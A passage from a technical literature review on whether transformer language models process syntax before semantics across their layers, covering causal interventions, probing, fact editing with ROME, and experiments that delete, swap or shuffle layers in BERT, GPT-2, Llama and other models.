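Three further studies used subject-verb agreement, where it is clear how a model should use the information. If the number of the subject changes, the verb should change too.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used no probe at all. They ran a model on a sentence and on a copy in which the subject had the opposite number, such as "mothers" for "mother". They then reran the original sentence with one neuron set to the value it had in the copy, and measured how far this moved the model toward the wrong verb:

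$$y = \frac{p(\text{wrong form})}{p(\text{correct form})}, \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{after}}}{y_{\text{before}}} - 1$$

If the wrong form starts out a tenth as likely as the correct one and the change makes it a fifth as likely, the effect is 0.2 / 0.1 − 1 = 1. They averaged this over 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and compared the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer.

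In GPT-2, the layers that mattered depended on whether anything stood between the subject and the verb. When the verb followed directly, as in "The athlete confuses", the effect grew toward the top of the network. When other words intervened, even a single adverb, the effect peaked at the very bottom, peaked higher in the upper-middle layers, and fell to zero at the top. This difference held in versions of GPT-2 with 6 to 48 layers, and Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, behaved similarly. XLNet showed the second pattern for every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that training on many different word orders made XLNet less likely to develop a separate method for neighboring words.

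They consider the upper-middle peak consistent with earlier probing results, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which did best slightly above the middle of BERT. They didn't probe GPT-2, so they are comparing different models as well as different methods.

This result fits poorly with the layer-order view, because agreement is purely syntactic and the neurons that influenced it most were in the upper half of the network. This may be partly because the effect is measured on the verb the model is about to produce. A neuron near the top may simply raise the probability of plural verbs after lower layers have identified the subject as plural. Changing one neuron at a time would also understate the role of a layer that spreads the information over hundreds of neurons, compared with one that concentrates it in a few.

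### Inside or outside a relative clause

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) reversed a property instead of removing it. The hidden verb in "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy" is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should be more likely to choose "are", which agrees with "officers".

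They trained linear probes to detect whether a word was inside a relative clause and used the directions of eight successive probes. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural, so that the probes wouldn't pick up the verb's number by accident. They then altered the hidden state *h* of the masked verb at one layer:

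$$h^{\text{inside}} = h^{N} + \alpha \sum_{w} \lvert w^{\top} h \rvert\, w, \qquad h^{\text{outside}} = h^{N} - \alpha \sum_{w} \lvert w^{\top} h \rvert\, w$$

Each *w* is one of the eight directions, scaled to length 1, and $h^N$ is *h* with its components along those directions removed. The sums put the hidden state on one side of all eight probes, and α, set to 4, controls how far it moves.

Before the change, BERT-base gave the wrong verb form an average probability of 8%. Moving the verb "inside" the clause raised that probability by up to 14 points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Moving it "outside" could help only a little overall, because BERT usually predicted the right form already, but it lowered the error probability by up to 16 points in sentences BERT had originally got wrong. The change had no significant effect where none was expected, such as in sentences without a relative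 clause or with two nouns of the same number. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.

The expected effect appeared only at layers 5 to 8 of BERT-base's 12 layers and at layers 12 to 17 of BERT-large's 24. Yet in BERT-base, probes identified whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the word vectors, so probe accuracy alone would have given almost no reason to choose the middle layers. This is the sharpest contrast between the two methods in these studies. The result supports the consensus that syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers, and is better evidence for it than probe accuracy. It also revises the layer-order view, which places syntax lower.

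### How number gets from the noun to the verb

The relative-clause study altered only the verb's hidden state. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tracked grammatical number from one word to another. They used amnesic probing to remove it from either the subject noun or the masked verb in Wikipedia sentences, and measured how often BERT-base then chose the wrong verb form. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT-base lost when they removed number at a given layer, where layer 0 is the word vectors.

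| Removed from | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing random directions cost at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point anywhere else.

The noun's grammatical number affected BERT's answer up to layer 8, and the verb's number affected it from layer 9, by which point BERT had passed the information on. A probe could still read number from the noun almost perfectly at every layer, including the last four, where removing it did not affect the answer.

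Probe accuracy was more informative at the masked verb, but it was high before BERT depended on the information there. Accuracy rose over the first seven layers and was nearly perfect from then on, while removing the information did no harm until layer 9. This is probably because the verb's position could still regain the information from the noun and other words after a removal at layer 7 or 8. Probes on later layers support this explanation, since the removals that hurt BERT's choice of verb were the same ones after which the information did not return.

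Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to see how the information got from the noun to the verb. Blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the verb from attending to the noun across layers 6 to 10, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the noun across layers 2 to 8, it fell by up to 40 points. Most of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words, over several layers.

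These results show that the layer-order view rests on a badly posed question, though they don't quite contradict it. BERT uses grammatical number in its lower layers for nouns and in its top layers for verbs. The directions that encode number also differ, since removing the verb's number directions from the noun did no harm, and neither did the reverse. A study that pooled nouns and verbs to find the layer where BERT "handles number" would average over two separate representations and miss the transfer between them.

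*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found similar dependence in GPT-style models. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a short list of features. Removing the "plural" features from a subject noun made the small model Pythia-70M produce singular verbs, and larger models from Google and Meta gave similar results. Only some of the features that marked plural nouns in Pythia-70M affected the verb, so the gap between encoded and used information also appears outside BERT and without probes.

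### Limits of removing information

Removal can damage more than its target. For example, a word's grammatical function is correlated with its position in the sentence, so a probe for function may use directions that also encode position. Giving the labels back is meant to detect such damage, and for dependency labels it did. With the word hidden, accuracy recovered only to 20%, compared with 57% originally, so the removal must have destroyed much other information. But even a full recovery doesn't rule out unintended damage. For the 12-tag parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66%, above its original level, because the correct tag of a hidden word is a strong hint that BERT never had. That hint could make up for unintended damage as well as the intended loss. Lasri and colleagues' swapped directions are a better safeguard, since they show that removing similar information from the wrong word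 has no effect.

The methods based on linear probes can also remove too little. Suppose that two entries of a hidden state had the same sign for plural nouns and opposite signs for singular ones. No weighted sum of the two entries would reveal whether the noun was plural, but the next layer's MLP could compute it easily. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that probes did better on later layers than the removal should have allowed, which suggests that such traces survive. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise more caution with negative results than with positive ones. The lack of an effect at layers 1 to 4 in their study may mean that BERT doesn't yet use relative clauses there, or that it uses them in a form their directions didn't capture.

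An altered hidden state may also be unlike anything the model normally produces, in which case the model's errors are weak evidence about its normal processing. When Ravfogel and colleagues doubled α from 4 to 8, BERT made more errors even in sentences where relative clauses were irrelevant. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions is a more extreme change. Finlayson and colleagues' method reduces this risk because every neuron takes a value from a real sentence, but combining one swapped neuron with thousands of unchanged ones is still artificial.

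The three grammar studies also tested no semantic property, so they can show where models use syntax but not whether they use meaning in later layers. By Graichen and colleagues' count, only 19% of studies of syntax in transformer language models use interventions, and those that look inside the models seldom cover phenomena on the border between syntax and semantics, such as coreference.

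## Editing, deleting and reordering layers in generative models, 2022 to 2026

The interventions on BERT mostly targeted grammar, one property at a time. From 2022, researchers tried to locate facts in GPT-style models, and then began to delete, swap and shuffle whole layers. Few set out to test the layer-order view, but their results bear on it because a model whose layers perform fixed steps in sequence should fail when researchers reorder them.

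### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

A GPT-style model usually continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states that this answer depends on. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves every hidden state.
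2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle". The model has lost much of its information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but the researcher copies one hidden state from the clean run back into its place and lets the later layers continue from it.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it brings back:

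$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues measured this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average, and restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Hidden states near the top of the network also had strong effects at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the answer is computed from them. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

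"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a prompt's subject, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt. It also conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, so that any one of them could store any fact.

To test the proposal, they rewrote facts by changing the weights of one middle MLP, a method they called ROME. It treats the MLP's second weight matrix *W* as a lookup table from keys to values, where the key is a vector for the subject and the value a vector for what the model associates with it. The edit adds one entry:

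$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Here $k_*$ is the key for "Space Needle" and $v_*$ is a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The matrix *C* summarizes the keys the layer normally receives, which helps limit the damage to other entries. The vector Λ is proportional to the gap between the old and new values.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training of a single layer on the new fact reached 99.6%, so this score alone does little to test the lookup-table theory. In a harder and more informative test with false statements, ROME's edits carried over to rewordings and left other facts unchanged, while the other methods did only one or the other.

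### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing finds where a model stores its facts. If so, editing a given fact should work best at the layers where tracing shows the largest effect. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, reproduces correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor edit.

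They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved in the probability *p* of the new answer:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the score had a slight negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

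That comparison makes tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failure of edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the editing task used the same noisy input as tracing.

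Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. The result is stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a layer than against Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. An intervention that shows which hidden states carry a piece of information in normal operation may not help identify the best weights to change.

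### Knowledge neurons and grammar

Also in 2022, Dai and colleagues argued that a model keeps each fact in two to five "knowledge neurons", individual entries inside its MLPs, which they found mostly in the top layers. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. Two of them, Jingcheng Niu and Gerald Penn, had re-analyzed the pipeline papers in 2022.

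The search raises a neuron step by step from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the probability of the right word. In the test sentences, BERT had to choose between forms such as "those horses" and "that horses". Across 283 combinations of determiner and noun, the search repeatedly picked two neurons, in the tenth and eleventh of BERT's 12 layers. It picked the first for every combination with "these" or "those", and the second for 93% of those with "this" and 75% of those with "that".

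When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, words such as "both" and "several" became less likely before plural nouns. So did "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, which only partly matches the grammatical rule. The effect was also small, as editing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the two forms.

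The neurons for grammar were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, so a method people had used to place facts in the upper layers places grammar there as well. Niu and colleagues call this a "refutation" of the view that syntax sits lower than semantics, but that is too strong. Measuring influence on the output word may favor neurons near the output, as in the earlier agreement experiments on GPT-2. Facts about the world are also different from the semantic roles and coreference that Tenney and colleagues had tested.

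Causal tracing did not show a clean division either. Niu and colleagues could not find separate early and late sites for grammatical agreement or for many individual facts. Edits with ROME were reliable for the exact wording edited but unreliable for other wording. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Another edit made the model write "is" after "the authors" but not after "the pilots".

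### Deleting, swapping and shuffling layers

Meng and colleagues had relied on an earlier finding that transformers tolerate changes to the order of their layers, but Hase and colleagues wrote that swapping layers arbitrarily greatly damages a model. In 2024, three groups published tests on a range of models, and the damage they found depended on which layers they moved and on the task.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made the smallest changes. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighboring layers, without retraining, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They then compared each edited model's predictions with the original's on text from a corpus of one million tokens. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy. Those figures can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic. Swapping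 the last two layers also broke the Pythia models, though not GPT-2. For the layers in between, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

In a strict pipeline, swapping two neighboring layers like this would put the parser before the tagger. The tolerance for such swaps suggests that neighboring layers in the middle don't depend on each other in that way. A looser order is still possible, because each swap moves a layer by only one place.

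Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, moved layers much further. They worked mainly with the 32-layer version of Meta's Llama 2 and with BERT-large, the model in which Tenney and colleagues had reported the pipeline. Leaving the first and last few layers in place, they changed how the middle layers ran:

- They skipped them.
- They ran them in reverse order, or in random orders.
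- They ran them side by side on the same input and averaged the results, either once or several times in a loop.
- They replaced all of them with copies of the center layer.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the center one did by far the most damage, and performance quickly fell to chance. The middle layers therefore do different things, even though they can use one another's output. Reversing their order did less damage than skipping them, and shuffling them randomly did even less. Sun and colleagues compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line. Each painter adds something different, and the picture survives if they change places.

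For the layer-order view, the reversal of BERT-large is the most relevant result, since a model that builds its semantic analysis on a finished parse should do very badly when the later layers run first. Two details weaken it. Performance fell steadily as more layers ran in reverse, so order mattered to some extent. The standard test for BERT also includes a round of training on each task, which gave the model a chance to adapt to its new arrangement. (The Llama 2 models had no such chance and also degraded gradually.)

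In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed entire blocks of layers from models with 32 to 80 layers. To choose the block, they measured the angle between the hidden state $h_\ell$ that enters it and the hidden state $h_{\ell+n}$ that leaves it *n* layers later:

$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

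A small angle means the block hardly changes the direction of the hidden state. The smallest angles were usually in the deeper layers, apart from the very last. After removing a block, Gromov and colleagues trained the model a little more to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side.

As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly level and then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came once 45% to 55% of the layers were gone in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models of the time. The models' ability to predict ordinary text declined smoothly from the start, and removing any number of layers lowered scores on grade-school math problems and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

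Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones matter for reasoning. Sun and colleagues also found math problems the most sensitive to changes in the layers. However, they call HellaSwag, which Gromov and colleagues count as reasoning, a "semantic" task, and in their tests it depended less on the order of layers than reasoning did. Conclusions about which layers handle a type of task therefore depend on how researchers label the tasks, as they did with the grammatical number of subjects in the studies of BERT.

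### Why a harmless deletion doesn't prove that a layer is idle

A layer may contribute to a model's output even if the model still works without it. The residual stream is a running total, so deleting layer 20 of an 80-layer model removes only that layer's contribution and leaves the rest in place, although the later contributions will change somewhat because those layers receive a different input. If several layers contribute overlapping information, a model can lose any one of them with little effect on its performance and still need the group.

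Later layers may also make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-weight language model and measured each layer's importance in two ways. To measure a layer's direct effect, they converted its output into scores for possible next tokens and recorded how much it added to the score of the model's preferred answer. They also replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recorded how far the answer's final score fell.

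For most prompts and layers, the second measure was smaller than the first. It should usually be at least as large, because damaging a layer also disrupts the later layers that build on it. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add much more to the correct answer's score, and some MLPs that had been lowering that score now lowered it less.

Suppose layer 18 normally adds 2 points to an answer's score, and layer 20 adds an extra 1.5 when layer 18 is deleted. The deletion then lowers the score by only half a point, so a researcher who relied on it would underestimate layer 18's contribution by three-quarters. The compensation is usually partial, and it isn't caused by randomly disabling components during training, since this model was trained without that. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether layer 20 also replaces the features that other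 layers needed from layer 18, or only layer 18's effect on the answer.

Layers also partly cancel one another's output in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later.

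To test whether the next layer was reacting to the first, they scaled the first layer's contribution up and down. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer in some cases supplied part of what was missing, which resembles self-repair. A closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B showed that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others by about half.

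Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds features for several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, a probe at a single layer may detect information that the next layer removes, and the layer where probing accuracy peaks would be a poor guide to which interpretation the model ends up using.

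GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without the pattern. Both were among the three that Lad and colleagues used to develop their stages of inference, so some of their observations may not carry over to newer models.

Deletion can also make a layer look more important than it is. In Pythia, attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives information only about the current token. Lad and colleagues point out that deleting the first layer gives the rest of the network an input unlike any it received in training. Some of the resulting collapse comes from that mismatch rather than from the loss of any particular function of the first layer.

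### Reading predictions before the last layer

A model turns its final hidden state into a prediction by normalizing it and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied the same step to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer ℓ. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", one could check at which layer "Seattle" first becomes the top choice.

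In the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models they studied, Lad and colleagues found that these early predictions moved very little toward the final prediction in the first half of the network and began to converge on it around the midpoint. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens also became common at roughly that point. They were most numerous about 85% of the way up, but neurons that lower probabilities outnumbered them in the last few layers.

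The logit lens works like an untrained linear probe that can detect an answer only in the form the last layer uses. If it doesn't detect "Seattle" at layer 15, the information may be missing or present in another form. Causal tracing suggests that some facts are present in another form, because the middle layers of GPT-2 XL already held information that could restore the answer. The lens is therefore better evidence of when an answer takes the form the last layer uses than of when the model computes it.

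### How newer models use their depth

The 2024 experiments left an apparent contradiction: models with more layers perform better, yet many can lose a large share of their layers and still pass a multiple-choice exam. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined it in newer models, mainly the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time on math problems and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

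$$\text{effect of skipping } s \text{ on } \ell = \frac{\lVert c_\ell - \bar{c}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert}$$

The experiment compared what each layer normally adds with what it adds when the model skips an earlier layer. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this little and had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. But the second-half layers mattered as much as the others for the token the model was about to produce.

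These findings revise the impression that deep layers are useless. According to Csordás and colleagues, the second half of the layers refines the current prediction in many fairly independent steps. Two other measurements support this account. The predictions that the logit lens read from earlier layers of the same model started to approach the final one at around the layer where the effect on later tokens faded, and the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream dropped sharply near the middle. Most of these measurements come from only ten math problems, though checks on other Llama and Qwen models gave similar results.

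If layers performed successive steps of reasoning, harder problems should use more of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with math problems of increasing difficulty and with questions that require several facts in a row. They summarized the results in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by the effect of skipping each layer. The score did not rise with difficulty. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reuses the score and calls it an "expected layer index". As with the expected layer of Tenney and colleagues, different patterns across layers can produce the same score. Csordás and colleagues also examined individual problems token by token, without averaging, and found no sign that later steps of a calculation took place in later layers.

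Their conclusion conflicts with the suggestion that deep layers do the reasoning. One way to reconcile the two is that a math answer has to be exactly right. Deleting layers that only refine the choice of the next token could change a 7 to an 8 and make a solution wrong, but leave a multiple-choice answer unchanged. Sun and colleagues give an example in which a model with altered layers seems to get the arithmetic wrong.

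Csordás and colleagues also compared two Qwen 2.5 models of different depths by training linear maps to predict the deeper model's hidden states from the shallower one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers. Tenney and colleagues had noticed the same thing in the two sizes of BERT. Absolute layer numbers are therefore of little use for comparing models of different depths.

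*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, both base and instruction-tuned. It calls for training methods that make better use of depth and for better-validated ways to measure it. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested models trained on protein sequences and again found that skipping late layers usually had little effect on the remaining computation. Proteins have no syntax or semantics in the linguistic sense, so at least part of the division of work by depth in these networks must come from their design or training method. The protein models that, like BERT, don't generate from left to right also had a second region of small effects in the early layers.

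Measuring how much of its depth a model uses is also different from identifying which layers can be removed. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) introduces a measure of this effective depth and tests it as a guide to pruning. A simpler score, based on how much each layer changes the hidden state, was better at picking layers to remove. But across the eight models studied, those with a low effective depth for their number of layers tended to tolerate more pruning.

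### Stages of inference and the layer-order view

Lad and colleagues proposed that GPT-style models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighboring tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic; early attention favors nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text that may help prediction | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress |
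| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens dominate the last layers |

The stages improve on the layer-order view because they describe work that a next-token predictor has to do. The layer-order view borrowed its categories from software with a different purpose, and a model does not have to produce a parse tree to predict the next token. The stages also explain why probes for linguistic properties often do best in the middle of a transformer and worse near the top. Liu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, when they described the upper layers as specialized for predicting words.

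The division near the midpoint has the best support. Csordás and colleagues found it in newer and larger models using several methods, including interventions. They did not find four stages, and they question some of the evidence for them. For instance, attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth, but the decline is gradual and could mean either that attention moves to more distant tokens or that it spreads over more tokens.

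Like the view they might replace, the stages assign named functions to successive regions of the network and rest partly on averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can occur at once and that the model may process some kinds of token differently. They put a question mark after "Stages of Inference" in their title, but in their abstract they call the stages "universal" on the basis of eight models. Readers who remember only the table could easily forget these qualifications, just as later citations of the pipeline paper dropped its qualifications.

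Lad and colleagues still place syntax before semantics within one of their stages. They write that during feature engineering, representations move from "shallower syntactic features to richer semantic features", but they cite three earlier works for this and don't test it. Their deletions and swaps could have tested it by comparing how much each early layer matters for grammar and for meaning, but they measured only overall next-token prediction. The benchmarks that Sun and colleagues and Gromov and colleagues used don't separate the two either, since a model needs both to answer an exam question.

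## Looking for the same order in newer and larger models

Much of what researchers know about syntax in transformer layers comes from BERT and its variants. Since 2025, several studies have looked for an order in newer models, or for a finer order than one between whole tasks. Most measured how accessible information is in each layer. Only one used an intervention to test the layer-order view, and it again studied BERT.

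### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, made the widest comparison. They probed 25 models in six languages for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

The study's claims about the pipeline differ between versions. Li and Subramani first posted it in June 2025, and the August 2025 version was about word identity and inflection. In another version, they tested eight tasks and reported that newer models still follow the classical order, with parts of speech and dependencies in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. The latest version, published in July 2026, covers only word identity and inflection and no longer claims that the pipeline persists, so the published paper doesn't support citing the study for that claim.

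The published paper still treats the layer-order view as background knowledge. Li and Subramani write that "extensive work has established" it for early transformers, citing the two 2019 papers and the 2020 survey, and mention Niu and colleagues' critique only in an appendix.

These are the accuracies of their linear probe on English, in percent, at five depths from the bottom of each model to the top.

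| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT-base | Word identity | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Inflection | 92.9 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Word identity | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Word identity | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
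| Qwen2.5-7B | Inflection | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Word identity | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

Inflection was easy to read at every depth. Word identity became harder to read in higher layers, but much less so in the newer models. Accuracy on it fell 35 points between the bottom and top of BERT-base and fewer than 14 in Llama and Qwen, where it also rose slightly again after the middle layers. In Turkish, where a word can have very many forms, average accuracy on word identity fell from about 95% to 25%.

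If grammar belonged to the lower layers, inflection should have become harder to predict from the higher ones, and it hardly did. But neither inflection nor dictionary form is a good test of the layer-order view. A probe can often get inflection from the word's ending, without using the rest of the sentence, and a word's dictionary form is closer to its spelling than to what the sentence means. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from, which makes dictionary forms harder to predict and may explain part of the gap between the two curves.

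They also used control tasks. For inflection in BERT-base, selectivity rose from 35 points in the bottom layer to 61 in the top layer. Accuracy rose by less than two points, so nearly all of the increase in selectivity came from the control task getting harder as the representations kept less information about word identity. The same thing had happened in ELMo's second layer.

For word identity, selectivity was low throughout. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that probes relied on surface correlations, but the task itself makes low selectivity likely. "Walked" nearly always belongs to "walk", so its real label is almost as fixed as its random one, and a probe can do well on both by memorizing. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores, so it is then small whatever the model encodes.

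The sample of 25 models also has limited variety. Twelve are the same six models before and after training to follow instructions. Another six are small models of one design, each trained on a single language. The largest has eight billion weights, compared with 70 billion in the Llama model that Csordás and colleagues used to study depth.

Li and Subramani also tested whether altering a word's hidden state would change the inflection their probe predicted from it. They took the average hidden state of words with one inflection, subtracted a multiple of the average for the others, and added the result to the hidden states of 1,000 test words. In most models, this changed the probe's prediction at least 98% of the time at every layer. But they didn't run the rest of the model to see whether it would write a different word, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the information the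 probe can read.

The abstract also states that this steering worked less well in the middle layers of models that compress their hidden states sharply there, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all the variation. The paper's results don't match this. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia showed the sharp compression, but steering clearly weakened only in DeBERTa, which compressed gradually, and the drop came about three-quarters of the way up the model's layers.

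### How BERT assembles a parse tree

*Derivational Probing* looks for an order within syntax by testing which parts of a parse tree a probe can recover in the earliest layers. It combines the structural probe, which predicts distances in the tree from hidden states, with Tenney and colleagues' expected layer metric.

The study divides the links of a tree into two groups. In "Maria sold her car in Boston", the macro structure is the main verb's links, from "sold" to "Maria", "car" and "in". The micro structures are the links inside the smaller phrases, from "car" to "her" and from "in" to "Boston". For each layer, the researchers trained a structural probe on a blend of that layer and all those below it, then used the probe to build the tree. They calculated each group's expected layer from the number of its links that were correct at each layer.

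They used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and took the reference trees from an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence types they tested, the macro structure had the highest expected layer. They call this a bottom-up derivation, in which BERT seems to work out the phrases first and then connect them to the verb.

The distance between words could again explain much of this result. "Her" and "car" are next to each other, as are "in" and "Boston", while "sold" is two words from "car" and three from "in". Links to the main verb are often longer than links inside a phrase, and the study doesn't compare links of equal length, although Slobodkin and colleagues had done so for whole tasks. All the links are also syntactic, so even if length played no part, the result wouldn't show where models process semantics.

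The order did not appear in GPT-2. In its small and medium versions, micro and macro structures had nearly the same expected layers, which the researchers describe as parallel derivation. They had designed the method for models that process the whole sentence at once. GPT-2's hidden state for "her" can't contain anything about "car", which comes later, so the difference may be due to the direction in which GPT-2 processes text rather than how each model builds syntax. The result is still relevant because GPT-2 is more similar to present-day chatbots than those models are.

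The researchers also tried to connect the order to BERT's behavior, using pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". In sentences where the model gave the wrong verb a higher probability, the macro structure formed earlier than usual in BERT-base and later than usual in BERT-large. They conclude that connecting the phrases too early or too late harms agreement.

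This conclusion rests on only 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large, out of 1,000 sentences. The error bars show variation between five training runs of the probe, not between sentences, so they don't reflect how small these groups are. The opposite results in the two models could mean that there is a best time in between, or that the failures have no consistent timing. A direct test would be to move the construction of the tree to another layer and check the verb, but the study includes no interventions.

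### An order within meaning

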